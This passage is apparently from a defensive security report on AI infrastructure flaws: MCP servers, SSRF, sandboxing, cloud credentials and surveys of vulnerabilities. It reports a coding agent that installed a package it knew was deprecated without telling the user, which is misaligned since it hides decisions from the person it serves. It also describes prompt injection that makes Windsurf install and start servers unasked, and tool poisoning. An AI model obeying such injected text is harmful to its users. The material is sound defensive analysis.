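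The protocol's maintainers take the same position in their current documents. They write in the Model Context Protocol project's security policy that a malicious server can already run code "by virtue of being run", and that the STDIO code in the official development kits "is not a sandbox". They still count a report as a vulnerability if an outsider can reach the affected code over a network or use it to escape a sandbox. In the security guide, they describe STDIO as "not inherently vulnerable" but make an exception for setups in which a separate proxy program starts servers on request. An attacker who takes over the web page that controls the proxy could use it to run commands.

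The maintainers have the better argument when people configure their own computers. Adding a local MCP server amounts to installing a program, and an installer that couldn't run anything would be useless. That argument doesn't cover web applications that accept commands from strangers, but the mistake there is mainly in the application. LiteLLM, a gateway for language models, fixed the flaw in version 1.83.7 without any change to the protocol.

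OX's argument is stronger than that suggests, because so many developers made the same mistake. The maintainer of pyzmq also blamed application developers, but the project later improved its warnings. MCP's maintainers could presumably make dangerous uses of STDIO harder to overlook while keeping the design.

It is less clear what a safer default would look like. Two of the products OX tested, Upsonic and Flowise, already limited users to a short list of approved programs, but OX got past both lists because some approved programs can start others. Other products removed STDIO from their web forms but still accepted it in requests. A development kit can't distinguish a command sent by the computer's owner from one sent by a stranger, so the application has to do so.

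Prompt injection weakens the assumption that configuration is trustworthy. OX found that a malicious web page could make Windsurf, a coding assistant, add a server to its configuration and start it without asking the user (CVE-2026-30615). The other coding assistants OX tested required at least one click, and their developers did not consider the behaviour a vulnerability. But a user might click without knowing what the change would do. The security guide now requires clients that offer one-click installation of local servers to show the full command and get explicit approval before running it. This should help users who read and understand the command.

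According to flyingpenguin, OX counted 7,374 vulnerable servers through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, and estimated that more than 200,000 were exposed. These figures, like Oligo's count of exposed ZeroMQ sockets, are better evidence of how widely people use the software than of how many machines an attacker could take over.

A company that checked only its MCP servers would miss some of these flaws. According to *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), which analyses 24 CVEs, one of the earlier STDIO flaws that OX cites is in a client and another is in a development kit.

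### What the surveys measure

Endor Labs studied 2,614 MCP implementations, and Kennedy reports that 82% of them "use file system operations prone to Path Traversal". Any server that opens files could count, including one that checks every path correctly, so the figure doesn't measure how many servers are vulnerable, although people sometimes repeat it that way. The same applies to the 34% that use functions related to command injection.

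Kennedy's list has no figure for SSRF. Secondary accounts often add that 36.7% of servers are exposed to it, but that number must come from another source.

Kraishan's August 2026 census is more useful because he measured how often his scanner was wrong. He scanned the code of 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry for suspicious patterns, then examined 42 findings of each type by hand. Only seven of the 42 command injection findings were real. Correcting for the false positives reduced the estimated share of servers with command injection from 1.06% to 0.18%, or about 25 servers. The estimated share with unchecked link fetching, which can allow SSRF, fell from 1.33% to 0.95%.

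The most common serious problem was a server open to a network without proper access control, at 6.8% after correction. Kraishan found no examples of tool poisoning, a much-discussed attack in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions for the model, but his scanner would have missed carefully disguised attacks.

His census did not cover path traversal, he alone judged the findings, and he scanned at most 40 files per project. The median server had one star on GitHub, where users star projects they like, so many may have hardly any users. But more popular servers were only slightly safer.

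Ananto and colleagues ran the servers instead of only reading their code. Their program, ToFu, infers what each argument means from a tool's description, sends the tool many hostile values for a minute, and checks the results. A path that leads outside the permitted folder counts as a failure even if the tool returns normally. ToFu reported 508 possible bugs. The researchers rejected 103 after checking them by hand and removed 152 duplicates, which left 253 bugs in 118 (43%) of the 273 servers they could run.

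Of the 253 bugs, 115 involved tools that returned hostile text without making it safe to display, and 58 let outsiders insert false entries in a log. Both kinds can matter, but they are usually much less serious than flaws that let an attacker take over a machine. There were also 64 path traversal flaws, seven SSRF flaws and three command injection flaws. Even if every path traversal flaw was in a different server, fewer than a quarter of the servers had one, far below 82%.

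The count of 253 is probably too low for the servers tested. Many tools failed before doing any real work, often because the researchers had no account for the service behind them. A later run with every check switched on found 13 more real bugs, including five SSRF flaws in one server for WordPress, the website software. It is less clear whether the 273 servers resemble the rest. The researchers started with 13,875 listings and kept only projects with at least ten stars that they could build and run. This excluded most servers that need a company's credentials, which may have had more careful developers or more for an attacker to steal.

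ToFu verifies bugs by sending hostile arguments straight to the tool, so it does not show that a stranger could get a model to send them. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) tries to show this by having an AI agent look for prompts that make a model trigger the flaw. When Ananto and colleagues ran VIPER-MCP on the same 273 servers, its code analysis flagged 48, and its agent confirmed an exploit in 11. Ananto and colleagues did not count four of those 11 as bugs, because the tools involved are meant to run commands or code.

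VIPER-MCP also missed real flaws. In one server, its analysis flagged an SSRF flaw that ToFu also found, but its agent tried only an ordinary public address and did not confirm the flaw. The share of servers that an attacker could exploit through a model is therefore probably between VIPER-MCP's 4% and ToFu's 43%, at least among servers like these.

The 36.7% figure for SSRF looks doubtful beside these studies. ToFu's seven SSRF flaws could affect at most 2.6% of its servers, and Kraishan's estimate is under 1%. Both studies undercount, but hardly by enough to explain the difference. Much of it may come from how SSRF is defined. A server on a user's laptop that fetches any address does only what the user could already do, so it has an SSRF flaw only if one assumes that an outsider can control the model's requests. A survey that assumes this of every server will report a much higher number.

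### Servers that change and servers nobody fixes

Even if a user checks a server before installing it, the server may soon change. Kraishan found that 51% of servers with more than one published version had changed their description, software packages or network address. In 370 cases (4.2%), the server kept its name in the registry but moved to a different host. Most of these moves were surely routine, but the protocol does not notify clients that already use the server. The registry also keeps no record of changes to the tools themselves.

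Other servers are no longer updated. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, describes a Glow Labs review of transcripts of people working with coding agents. In one case, the user asked for a GitHub server, and the agent chose an old Anthropic reference server over the one that GitHub maintains. Anthropic's version is in an archive and, according to the archive's front page, will receive no security updates.

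Glow Labs studied only sessions in which an agent installed or suggested an abandoned server. It concluded that in 98% of them, the agent had apparently recalled the old name from its training data. The figure explains why agents choose these servers but doesn't measure how often they do.

Glow Labs found four serious flaws in the abandoned servers. The worst is in a server that lets a model control a web browser. An attacker can use prompt injection to make the server start any program on the machine in place of the browser. The user has agreed only to web browsing, but the coding agent treats that approval as covering the call that starts the program. The maintainers declined to fix the flaw because they had archived the server in May 2025. Nobody had reported attacks when Zorz wrote.

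The abandoned packages had more than 17.3 million downloads after July 2025. Automated systems can download a package many times, so there were probably far fewer users, but people clearly still install them. Company security tools may not detect the packages, because the flaws have no CVE numbers and the agent downloads and runs the servers directly, so they don't appear in a project's list of required software.

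Telling agents to check a package first may not be enough. In one session the agent looked up the package, learned that its owner had marked it deprecated, and installed it anyway without telling the user. Nadav Claude Cohen of Glow told Zorz that only the package owners can protect people who keep using the old servers, by fixing the bugs. One last repaired release would protect most new installations, even if the maintainers never updated the code again.

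## Isolation, network limits and credentials

The owners of the archived MCP servers may never fix them, and operators of maintained software can also wait a long time for a fix. In July 2026, SGLang had six publicly known flaws with no patches. An operator who can't install a fix can still limit what an attacker would gain by exploiting the flaw.

### Repair and containment

Containment limits what any fault in a component can reach, including faults that nobody has found yet, while a repair removes one known fault. Microsoft's developers both updated FFmpeg and moved it into an environment without network access.

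Snyk's *Building Secure MCP Servers* describes servers whose developers wanted a model to read a database but not change it. The servers checked that each query began with the command for reading data, but in PostgreSQL, a common database, such a query can also call administrative functions. Developers could block those functions, but they would have to think of all of them. Snyk also recommends giving the server a database account with read-only access to certain tables. The database then blocks changes to the data even if a query gets past the check.

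The account can still leak everything in the tables it can read, so the developer should also repair the check. Replacing pickle with a plain data format is also a repair, and a broad one, because it removes a whole type of fault from a channel.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits which files, network connections and other programs a component can use. It suits a decoder well, because a decoder can work without a network connection or credentials. An attacker who took over a decoder sandboxed without either could not contact an internal database and would find no cloud keys to steal.

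An attacker who takes control of a sandboxed video decoder could still crash it or return frames that were not in the video. If the same sandbox decodes the next customer's file, the attacker may be able to read that file, so a fresh sandbox for each file is safer. A flaw in the sandbox software or the operating system could also let the attacker out.

Many operators run components in containers, but a container can have a lot of access unless someone restricts it. vLLM's optional demonstration tools include a code interpreter, which runs model-written code in a Docker container. vLLM's maintainers warn that this container has no network isolation by default. The code may be able to reach internal services, including the metadata service and PyTorch Distributed's unprotected channels. An outsider who influences the code through prompt injection might get the same access as through a flawed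 link fetcher. The maintainers suggest considering a stricter sandbox for production use.

The Model Context Protocol security guide recommends that clients start local tool servers in a sandbox with few privileges and let the user grant more, such as access to a particular folder. Clients do not have to do this to comply.

Sandboxing the decoder slows the system somewhat, because the decoder has to pass its frames to the inference server. An uncompressed high-definition frame is about 6 megabytes, so 32 frames are about 200 megabytes. Copying them should take well under a second, and the two programs can avoid the copy by sharing a block of memory. Decoding on a graphics processor is harder to isolate, because the decoder needs access to the processor's driver, which other jobs on the machine may also use.

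### Rules on outbound traffic

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice for web developers, recommends in *A10:2021* (2021) that software that fetches remote files be put in a separate network. It also advises operators to block all nonessential internal traffic and not to rely on lists of forbidden addresses. A fetcher with no route to the internal network cannot reach a machine there, even if its developer left the machine's address off the list.

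One way to enforce this is an egress proxy, a program that makes outbound connections for other programs. The fetcher has to send every request to the proxy, including those that follow redirects. The proxy looks up the website's address and refuses to connect if the address is internal. The operator also has to block direct connections from the fetcher so that it can't bypass the proxy.

Network rules also apply to code where the developers forgot to add an address check. vLLM's batch runner skipped the project's check, but a firewall would still have applied to its connections. A firewall also applies when a video file makes FFmpeg open a connection.

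MCP clients need such rules too. When a client logs in to a tool server, it fetches several web addresses that the server supplies, and a malicious server can supply internal addresses. A hosted chatbot that lets users add their own tool servers therefore has a second link fetcher, though its developers may not recognize it as one. The Model Context Protocol guide recommends egress proxies for clients that run on servers.

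Traffic that stays on one machine usually doesn't pass through a network firewall. OWASP's *C10* (2024) points out that services that accept only local connections often have no login, and that server-side request forgery can reach them. For this reason, MDN's *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* advises against running a fetcher alongside sensitive services. vLLM's built-in fetcher runs inside the inference server, so operators who use it can't follow this advice.

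bbvch-ai's *Docker Network Isolation* describes an AI platform that divides its components among five Docker networks. The databases have no outside access. Components that need the internet use a network that carries only outbound traffic, and they cannot contact one another through it. Keeping the containers apart does not necessarily protect other machines in the building, because a container on Docker's default network may still be able to reach them. The operator has to block those machines separately.

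### Credentials and the metadata service

Giving credentials narrow permissions probably matters more than making them expire quickly, because an attacker's program can copy a storage folder in minutes.

According to *Server Side Request Forgery*, a University of Wisconsin text, the 2019 breach of the bank Capital One involved a misconfigured firewall and a server that accepted an outside connection and forwarded a request it should have refused. The attacker obtained credentials this way and later used them to control other resources. The text also argues that the unusual address in the request should have triggered an alarm. A link fetcher rarely has a good reason to contact the metadata service, so its operator could set a similar alarm.

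Amazon introduced a stricter version of its metadata service in 2019. A program must first request a secret token, using a type of request that websites rarely need, and then include it in every later request. The token lasts at most six hours and works only on the machine that requested it. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* reports that the stricter version would stop "the vast majority" of the SSRF flaws its staff analysed.

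Google Cloud's metadata service uses a simpler check: it refuses any request without a special header, according to *View and query VM metadata*. This stops an attacker who controls only the address of a request. Amazon's staff consider a fixed header weaker than a token because they found many flaws that also let an attacker set headers.

Neither check offers much protection against an attacker who can run code on the machine, because that code can request metadata just as legitimate software does. Google Cloud's *About VM metadata* warns that any process able to query the service can read all its values, including any private keys the operator has stored there. A decoder with a memory error therefore needs a sandbox that blocks access to the metadata service, whichever version the cloud provider offers.

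The older version of Amazon's instance metadata service remains available on some machines. According to AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options*, a new machine accepts both versions if the operator, the account settings and the disk image all leave the version unspecified. Requiring the newer version breaks software that supports only the older one. An operator could turn the service off on a machine that only runs a fetcher or decoder, provided nothing on that machine needs it.

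Amazon limits how many network hops the reply containing the token can make, and a limit of one normally keeps the token on the machine. A container often adds a hop, so a limit of one can break legitimate software. AWS's *IMDSv2* says that Amazon Linux 2023 requires the newer version but sets the limit to two so that containers work. A forum answer in AWS re:Post's *docker is not able to pick iam role* points out that this limit may let every container on the machine use the machine's role. On a shared GPU machine, a decoder could then obtain credentials meant for the inference server.

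A hop limit of one does not reliably keep programs in Amazon's container service away from the metadata service. Latacora's *ECS on EC2* (2025) discusses the mistaken assumption that it does. For instance, a container that shares the machine's own network presumably adds no hop. Amazon's support site, AWS re:Post, recommends blocking containers from using the machine's role. The container service can give each container a separate role instead.

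Some tool servers also misuse credentials by accepting a token issued for another service and passing it on unchanged. The MCP specification forbids this and requires a server to accept only tokens issued for it. Otherwise, someone who stole a token for one service could use it through another, and the logs might not show who made the request.

Credentials with narrow permissions help less inside a vLLM cluster, because vLLM may copy them to the other machines. vLLM's maintainers suggest listing the secrets it should not copy, or supplying them through a secrets manager. They concede that this alone would not create a real boundary, because Ray already gives so much control to anyone who can connect.

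### Logins and private interfaces

A login keeps strangers from using an inference server directly, but it does not protect internal sockets that lack their own login. vLLM's maintainers therefore tell operators to block all incoming connections except those to the server's web interface, and to put machines that share a model on an isolated network.

Operators can easily miss an interface. vLLM, for example, has an optional gRPC interface alongside its web interface, with no login or encryption on the gRPC one. Both listen on the same network address but on different ports. Anyone who can connect to the gRPC interface can run the model and, in some setups, shut it down.

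An isolated network keeps outsiders away from internal messages but does not authenticate the machines inside it, so an attacker who took over one machine could still send messages to the rest. The operator can add encryption and authentication with separate software, but this causes some delay and means more certificates to manage. The delay matters because the machines may exchange messages many times while producing one answer.

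Logins also do little to limit what a caller may do. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* describes six changes to MCP's login system in the July 2026 revision. They fix real problems, but operators still have to approve or refuse each request and keep a record of it. Tigera sells security software and so has a commercial interest in this point, but it fits the earlier example of an assistant that could open every employee's folder.

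One measurement suggests that many exposed systems lack even a login. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 AI endpoints exposed to the internet. Only 2%, or about 735, had an HTTP authentication gate, which requires credentials before a web server responds. That 2% might exclude applications that ask for a password on a public page.

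The sample also includes only exposed endpoints, not servers behind a firewall or on a private network, so the figure cannot show what share of all AI servers lack a login. Mysterium sells VPN services and benefits from public concern about exposed systems. The result is still plausible because inference servers such as vLLM require no login by default, and it resembles the finding in *Exposed by Design* that few public MCP servers used OAuth.

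### Removing permissions from the video request

The chatbot that received a video link needs few permissions for each part of the job. The table covers a setup in which each component runs separately and the operator hosts the model.

| Component | What it needs | What the operator can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Connections from users, login records, a route to the fetcher and inference server | Access to unrelated internal systems |
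| Link fetcher | The link and access to public websites | The internal network, the metadata service, customer keys and the conversation |
| Decoder | One downloaded file and enough memory to unpack it | All network access, credentials and other users' files |
| Inference server | The frames, the user's words and the model's weights | Internet access and permission to change the weights |
| Tool server | Permission to write in one folder | Internet access, the rest of the disk and the ability to start other programs |
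| File store | Space for the customer's files | Outbound connections and permission to run uploaded files |

An operator can disconnect the decoder from the network completely, but the fetcher is harder to isolate because it needs internet access to download the video. It should be able to reach public addresses, but nothing internal except the proxy and the program that collects the file.

Even then, the fetcher can leak any data it has to any public website. If it receives only the link, it has little to leak. But if the model chooses the links, a prompt injection could make it put private text in the URL, and an ordinary outbound rule would allow the request.

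By default, the vLLM inference server fetches and decodes the video itself, unlike the arrangement in the table. An operator could instead download the video with a separate program and include the data in the request, so that vLLM would not need internet access to fetch media. Encoding the data for the request makes it about a third larger, and vLLM would still decode the video in its own process unless the operator also moved decoding elsewhere.

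A company assistant that reads both public websites and private documents does not fit the table either. Two fetchers would probably be safer than one with access to both networks. The internal fetcher could use the employee's own permissions and have no route to the internet.

### Shared machines, broad tools and defaults

Isolating customers from one another can be expensive because GPU memory is scarce. vLLM does not isolate customers who share a server, and its maintainers recommend running a separate copy for each customer if isolation is necessary. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so ten copies would need 1.4 terabytes for the weights alone.

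When customers share a vLLM server, it can reuse its work on text that begins more than one prompt, so later answers start sooner. The difference in time can reveal whether another customer recently sent a prompt with a particular beginning (CVE-2025-46570). The maintainers cite research in which this signal was almost perfectly reliable for beginnings of only eight tokens (words or parts of words). An operator can prevent reuse between customers by adding a secret value for each one, but vLLM then has to repeat more work. This uses fewer resources than running separate copies of the model, though the maintainers do not consider it a full boundary.

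Some tools need broad access to be useful. A coding agent, for example, may need to download packages, run programs and change many files. An operator can protect everything outside the project by running the agent on a disposable machine that holds only that project and a credential limited to it. The agent could still damage the project or send its code to a website it is allowed to contact. Restricting its network access to an approved package server would reduce the risk of leaking code, but might prevent it from looking things up on the web.

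Most of this work falls to operators. vLLM's maintainers cannot know which machines on a customer's network are sensitive, and some strict settings would break legitimate installations. That is a fair reason to leave network rules to operators, but a weaker one for permissive settings inside the program. According to OpenVINO's *Security Considerations*, its inference server by default does not follow redirects and rejects all media links until the operator lists permitted domains. But it requires no login unless the operator sets a key, so someone who installs it without reading the guide is protected from malicious links but not from strangers who want to use the model.

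## Whether these count as AI vulnerabilities, and how common they are

A chatbot's file store can have the same path traversal flaw as a photo-sharing website. Whether that makes it an "AI vulnerability" depends on what one means by the term. It has at least three meanings:

- A flaw in any product that contains AI. vLLM's link fetcher qualifies, and so does a missing login on a chatbot's settings page.
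- A flaw reached through a model's behaviour. For example, a tool might run a command that the model wrote after reading a malicious web page.
- A flaw in the model itself, such as a readiness to obey jailbreaks.

Most flaws in decoders, inference servers and file stores are AI vulnerabilities only in the broadest sense. Attackers can also reach many flaws in tool servers through a model. Researchers have counted AI vulnerabilities using broader and narrower definitions, and their totals differ enormously.

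### Coding flaws in GitHub advisories

Shifat and colleagues began with close to the broadest meaning. They searched GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for general terms such as "gpt", the names of model companies, and the names of tools such as vLLM and LangChain. The search produced the 295 advisories and 133 packages mentioned earlier.

A keyword search also finds software that merely mentions AI, so Shifat and colleagues asked whether each package would still have a purpose without language models. They found that 84 packages (226 advisories) would not. Another 16 packages (34 advisories) were general tools that developers often use with models, such as certain databases. The remaining 33 packages (35 advisories) had little to do with language models, so about 12% of the advisories arguably don't belong in the count. The problem is worse for short names such as MCP. *Tracing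 MCP Security Vulnerabilities* kept 24 of the 119 records that matched its search for the term, partly because the letters also have meanings in chip packaging and healthcare.

The 295 advisories used 99 CWE types. The most common, appearing 24 times, was code injection (CWE-94), which lets an outsider's text run as part of a program. The table gives the types most relevant here.

| Type of flaw | Appearances | Share of 295 advisories |
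|---|---|---|
| Code injection (CWE-94) | 24 | 8.1% |
| Unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) | 22 | 7.5% |
| Command injection (CWE-77) | 22 | 7.5% |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 18 | 6.1% |
| Server-side request forgery (CWE-918) | At most 11 | At most 3.7% |

The SSRF figure in the last row is an upper limit because SSRF is not among the ten most common types, and the two least common of those appear 11 times each. An advisory can have several types, so adding the shares could count some advisories more than once.

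Shifat and colleagues found no new type of coding weakness. Advisories can only use types already in the CWE catalogue, which could hide a new one. But the catalogue does have an entry for software that fails to check a generative model's output, CWE-1426, according to PointGuard AI's *MITRE Adds AI-Related Weaknesses to the CWE Framework*. That entry is not among the ten most common. Perhaps few maintainers know about it, or they find "command injection" more useful because it describes the mistake they have to fix.

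Many of these familiar flaws were serious. About two thirds of the advisories had a high or critical severity rating, and about a fifth had no fix when the researchers collected the data.

### Why one flaw can have two kinds of label

A CWE type describes a programmer's mistake, while OWASP's list of ten risks for applications built on language models describes how such an application becomes exposed. Two of the researchers used this list to label 100 advisories chosen at random from those for packages that depend on language models or often accompany them. An advisory could receive several labels.

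The labelers worked independently at first, and their labels agreed with a kappa of 0.76. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as a perfect score, so the labels were fairly consistent. The most common labels were supply chain (44 advisories), excessive agency (20) and prompt injection (18). Excessive agency means a model has more permissions or independence than it should.

When a tool puts unchecked text from a model into a command, the coding mistake is command injection. Three OWASP labels also fit: prompt injection, because an attacker can steer the model; improper output handling, because the application uses the model's output without checking it; and excessive agency, because the tool can run commands. Seven of the 100 advisories had all three labels. The CWE type helps a programmer fix the tool, and the OWASP labels might lead its designer to ask whether it needs to run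 commands at all.

The supply chain label covers ordinary mistakes in a component that other applications use, as well as poisoned models and malicious packages. It accompanied OS command injection (CWE-78) nine times and missing authentication six times. Almost any flaw in a popular library could qualify, so the supply chain figure is easy to misread as a count of poisoned models and malicious packages.

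The labels also allow a rough estimate of how many flaws involve a model's behaviour. After allowing for overlaps, about 29 of the 100 advisories had at least one of the three labels in the command example. This probably overestimates how many flaws need a model, because the researchers did not ask whether an attacker could reach the same code directly.

### Flaws that need a model

*Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines 529 vulnerabilities in 77 open-source projects. It classes 431 (81.5%) as traditional and 98 (18.5%) as specific to language models.

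The second figure is easy to misread because it includes 28 cases of unsafe deserialization while loading a model, where a malicious model file exploits the loader before the model has produced any output. Only 24 of the 529 vulnerabilities (4.5%) arose because software trusted a model's output. Prompt injection could lead to running code or commands in 11 of these, and to SSRF in one.

Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, use a stricter definition. They call a vulnerability "LLM-in-the-loop" if exploiting it must involve a language model. The model might write code that the application runs, choose a tool or its arguments, or produce text that other software displays or interprets unsafely. If the flaw is in a system built around a language model but the attack doesn't depend on what the model does, they call it an "LLM-ecosystem"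 vulnerability. Their examples include a path traversal flaw in Open WebUI, a chat interface, and an SSRF flaw in the LiteLLM gateway.

Five researchers independently labelled 2,888 vulnerability records for 230 open-source components listed by huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI software, and then discussed their disagreements. The resulting dataset, LiLCVE, has 116 vulnerabilities, 41 in the loop and 75 in the ecosystem. The researchers judged the other 2,772 to be unrelated to language models, although all were in components that huntr lists.

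Ma and colleagues also report that a model was a necessary step in only 11 of the 1,229 vulnerabilities in LLMSCBench, an earlier dataset.

| Source | Vulnerabilities examined | Involving a model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Shifat and colleagues, labelled sample | 100 | About 29 |
| Wang and colleagues | 529 | 24 (4.5%) |
| Ma and colleagues | 2,888 | 41 (1.4%) |
| LLMSCBench | 1,229 | 11 (0.9%) |

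The count of 41 might be too low, because the researchers left out cases with insufficient evidence. It might also be too high, because one of the 41 is in an MCP server, and *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* describes coding flaws in such servers as exploitable without a model. Framelink's command injection flaw could be exploited with or without a model, and a definition based on whether a model *must* be involved doesn't work well for such cases.

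Flaws with a model in the loop are rare in these datasets but tend to be severe. Ma and colleagues found that 21 of the 41 such flaws (51.2%) were rated critical. That share is higher than the share among ecosystem vulnerabilities, but their paper gives the difference as both 15.5 and 28.8 percentage points, perhaps because it uses different comparison groups. The high ratings make sense because 20 of the 41 flaws involve running code or expressions that a model generated.

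Even these flaws can have conventional fixes. LlamaIndex, a library for connecting models to data, ran database queries written by a model, and a malicious query could create files on the server. When Ma and colleagues asked an AI coding agent to fix this, it blocked certain words, which also blocked harmless queries. LlamaIndex's developers had instead used the database's own controls to refuse the dangerous action. Their fix resembles Snyk's advice to give a tool server a read-only database account, and it works regardless of why the model wrote the query.

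### Flaws in the model itself

Advisories contain little about flaws in models themselves, largely because of how the CVE system defines a vulnerability. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that adversarial prompts, poisoned training data and data leakage resemble vulnerabilities but do not fit the CVE definition. NVIDIA releases its own models, so it has some stake in this position.

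An AI working group in the CVE system made a similar point, saying that most problems arise in applications and not in the models they use, according to minutes of the CVE Board. The group was drafting guidance on when AI flaws should receive CVE numbers, with prompt injection and model deserialization among its main subjects. A flaw in how an application handles a model's output may therefore get a CVE number, while a jailbreak that only makes the model say something forbidden probably won't.

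A low count of model flaws is therefore not evidence that models are robust. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of AI agents to sort CVE entries from 2021 to 2025 into non-AI, AI supply chain and adversarial AI categories.

### Old flaws in packages that models depend on

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found 890 known vulnerabilities in the packages used by the source code of 52 open-source language models. The median time from the release of the first affected version to disclosure was 56.2 months, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of 698 Python packages.

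Three well-known packages accounted for 71% of the vulnerabilities: TensorFlow, a machine learning framework; Django, a website framework; and Ansible, a tool for managing servers. In 2021, the peak year, TensorFlow alone had 200 of the 239 vulnerabilities. This is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' suggestion that packages used by language models may receive less scrutiny.

Another problem with the comparison is that the later study had more time for very old flaws to come to light, which would raise its median. It also measured time until public disclosure, which can come long after a flaw is discovered. Developers had fixed 68.9% of the vulnerabilities before disclosure. The 56.2-month figure is good evidence that flaws in these packages can stay out of public view for years, but much weaker evidence that AI software is worse than other Python software. The old mistake in FFmpeg's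 H.264 decoder stayed hidden for far longer than 56.2 months.

Liu and colleagues also checked which package versions the models' developers had specified. Of the 33 projects that listed their requirements, 25 allowed at least one version with a known vulnerability, though some may never use the vulnerable function. Only nine of the 52 projects had accepted any code changes related to vulnerabilities. When developers did update a vulnerable package, half the updates came within 11 days of the fixed version's release, so the difficulty for most of these projects seems to be that nobody is checking for vulnerabilities.

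### SSRF in the records and in the news

SSRF makes up a small share of the flaws in each of these collections. Wang and colleagues found 23 ordinary SSRF flaws among their 529 vulnerabilities (4.3%), compared with 121 path traversal flaws (22.9%). SSRF is not among the ten most common types in the data from Liu and colleagues, so it accounts for at most 24 of the 890 vulnerabilities (2.7%).

Path traversal's share varies much more, from 3.3% (29 of 890) in Liu and colleagues' data to nearly 23% in Wang and colleagues' collection. About two thirds of the latter came from huntr, where bounty hunters choose what to look for, so the collection may reflect their interests as much as the software's weaknesses.

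News coverage can give a different impression of how common SSRF is. One of the most widely reported cases was CVE-2024-27564, a flaw in a PHP project called "chatgpt" by its developer, known as dirk1983. OpenAI did not make the project, which provided a web page for talking to OpenAI's chatbot. One of its scripts fetched pictures without properly restricting which addresses it could fetch them from. According to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Tool Vulnerability Exploited Against US Government Organizations*, someone reported the flaw in September 2023, and it became public the following March.

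A year later, the security company Veriti announced that attackers were exploiting the flaw. Veriti's post, republished as Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Under Attack* (2025), wrongly placed it in "OpenAI's ChatGPT infrastructure". Paganini's *ChatGPT SSRF bug quickly becomes a favorite attack vector* (2025) made the same mistake, as did the law firm Quarles' alert, *Warning! ChatGPT Exploit Used by Threat Actors in Cyber Attacks*. SecurityWeek identified the affected software correctly, as did ThaiCERT's *SSRF Vulnerability in Open-Source ChatGPT Developed by Chinese Developer Exploited in Attacks* (2025).

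The official record had added to the confusion by describing the product simply as "ChatGPT". OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-27564* (2024) shows that the description changed on March 20, 2025. It now refers to dirk1983's source code and calls the repository's name "misleading". The next day, Hackread's *Hackers Exploit ChatGPT with CVE-2024-27564, 10,000+ Attacks in a Week* carried a statement from OpenAI that the flaw did not affect ChatGPT and that the company had worked with NIST to correct the entry.

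This is an AI vulnerability only in the broadest sense. An attacker supplied the address directly to the picture script, so the model played no part. The flaw would have been the same if the page had displayed weather forecasts instead of a chatbot's answers. It is defensible to count this as a flaw in a product that contains AI, but wrong to attribute it to OpenAI.

Veriti reported 10,479 attack attempts in a week from a single address. A program that scans the internet can send that many requests without knowing whether any of the targets run the software, so the figure shows that someone was looking for the flaw but is little evidence of how many servers had it. Veriti also said that 35% of the organizations it analysed were unprotected, but it meant that their firewalls and similar defences were badly configured, not that they had installed the PHP project.

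Databases still treat the flaw differently. OSV's *CVE-2024-27564* (2024) has been marked as withdrawn since May 4, 2026, while MITRE's *CVE-2024-27564* (2024) remains published. The copy of NVD's record in GCVE (2024) has the corrected English description, but its Spanish translation still names ChatGPT. Depending on the database and the language, a keyword search could find the flaw, miss it or return a record that attributes it to the wrong company.

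### What advisory counts leave out

Counts like these mostly cover open-source software. Microsoft's unnamed video-processing product, for example, would not appear in any of them. Advisories can't show whether the major hosted chatbots have more or fewer such flaws than open-source servers. The chatbots might have fewer because they have larger security teams, or more because they have more features.

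They also include only flaws that someone has found and reported. A project may have many advisories because its developers are careless, or because they are attentive and many outside researchers examine it. According to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026), Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security cautioned against treating a rising number of CVEs as a catastrophe, because the program exists to name vulnerabilities and people are getting better at finding them. A rise in advisories about AI software could likewise reflect more searching, more software or worse code.

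An advisory also doesn't give the number of installations at risk. Wang and colleagues checked the versions of 63,243 AI services they could reach over the internet and found that 45.6% were running a version with at least one known, remotely exploitable vulnerability. Ollama, Open WebUI and Dify (a platform for building AI applications) accounted for over 90% of the vulnerable services.

The number of CVEs was a poor guide to this exposure. AnythingLLM, another chat interface, had nearly 50 CVEs, but only about 50 of the exposed services were running vulnerable versions of it, while Ollama had 17 CVEs and 5,534 vulnerable services. The counts of vulnerable services are based on version numbers, so some of these services may have had the affected feature turned off or a gateway that blocked the attack. The scan would also have missed private servers, which an attacker might still reach from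 inside a company's network.

Shared components make affected products even harder to count, because a flaw in FFmpeg gets one CVE no matter how many programs include it.

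## Bug bounties, public disclosure and attacks in the wild

Outsiders can't read a hosted chatbot's code, so they usually learn of a flaw only if the person who found it or the company that fixed it publishes the details.

### The flaw in ChatGPT's Actions

A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a user has set up for a particular purpose. Its creator can connect it to outside services through Actions by supplying the services' web addresses. Jacob Krut, a security engineer at Open Security, was building a custom GPT when he found that OpenAI did not properly validate these addresses, according to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure*.

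This was server-side request forgery (SSRF). Krut could make OpenAI's system contact the metadata service of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and obtain an access token for the identity ChatGPT used there. An attacker would have set up the connection themselves, so they would not have needed to mislead the model.

Krut reported the flaw through OpenAI's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws. OpenAI rated it high severity and patched it quickly. Krut then published the details, and *ChatGPT Exploited Through SSRF Flaw in Custom GPT Actions* (Underhill, 2025) reported them on November 13, 2025.

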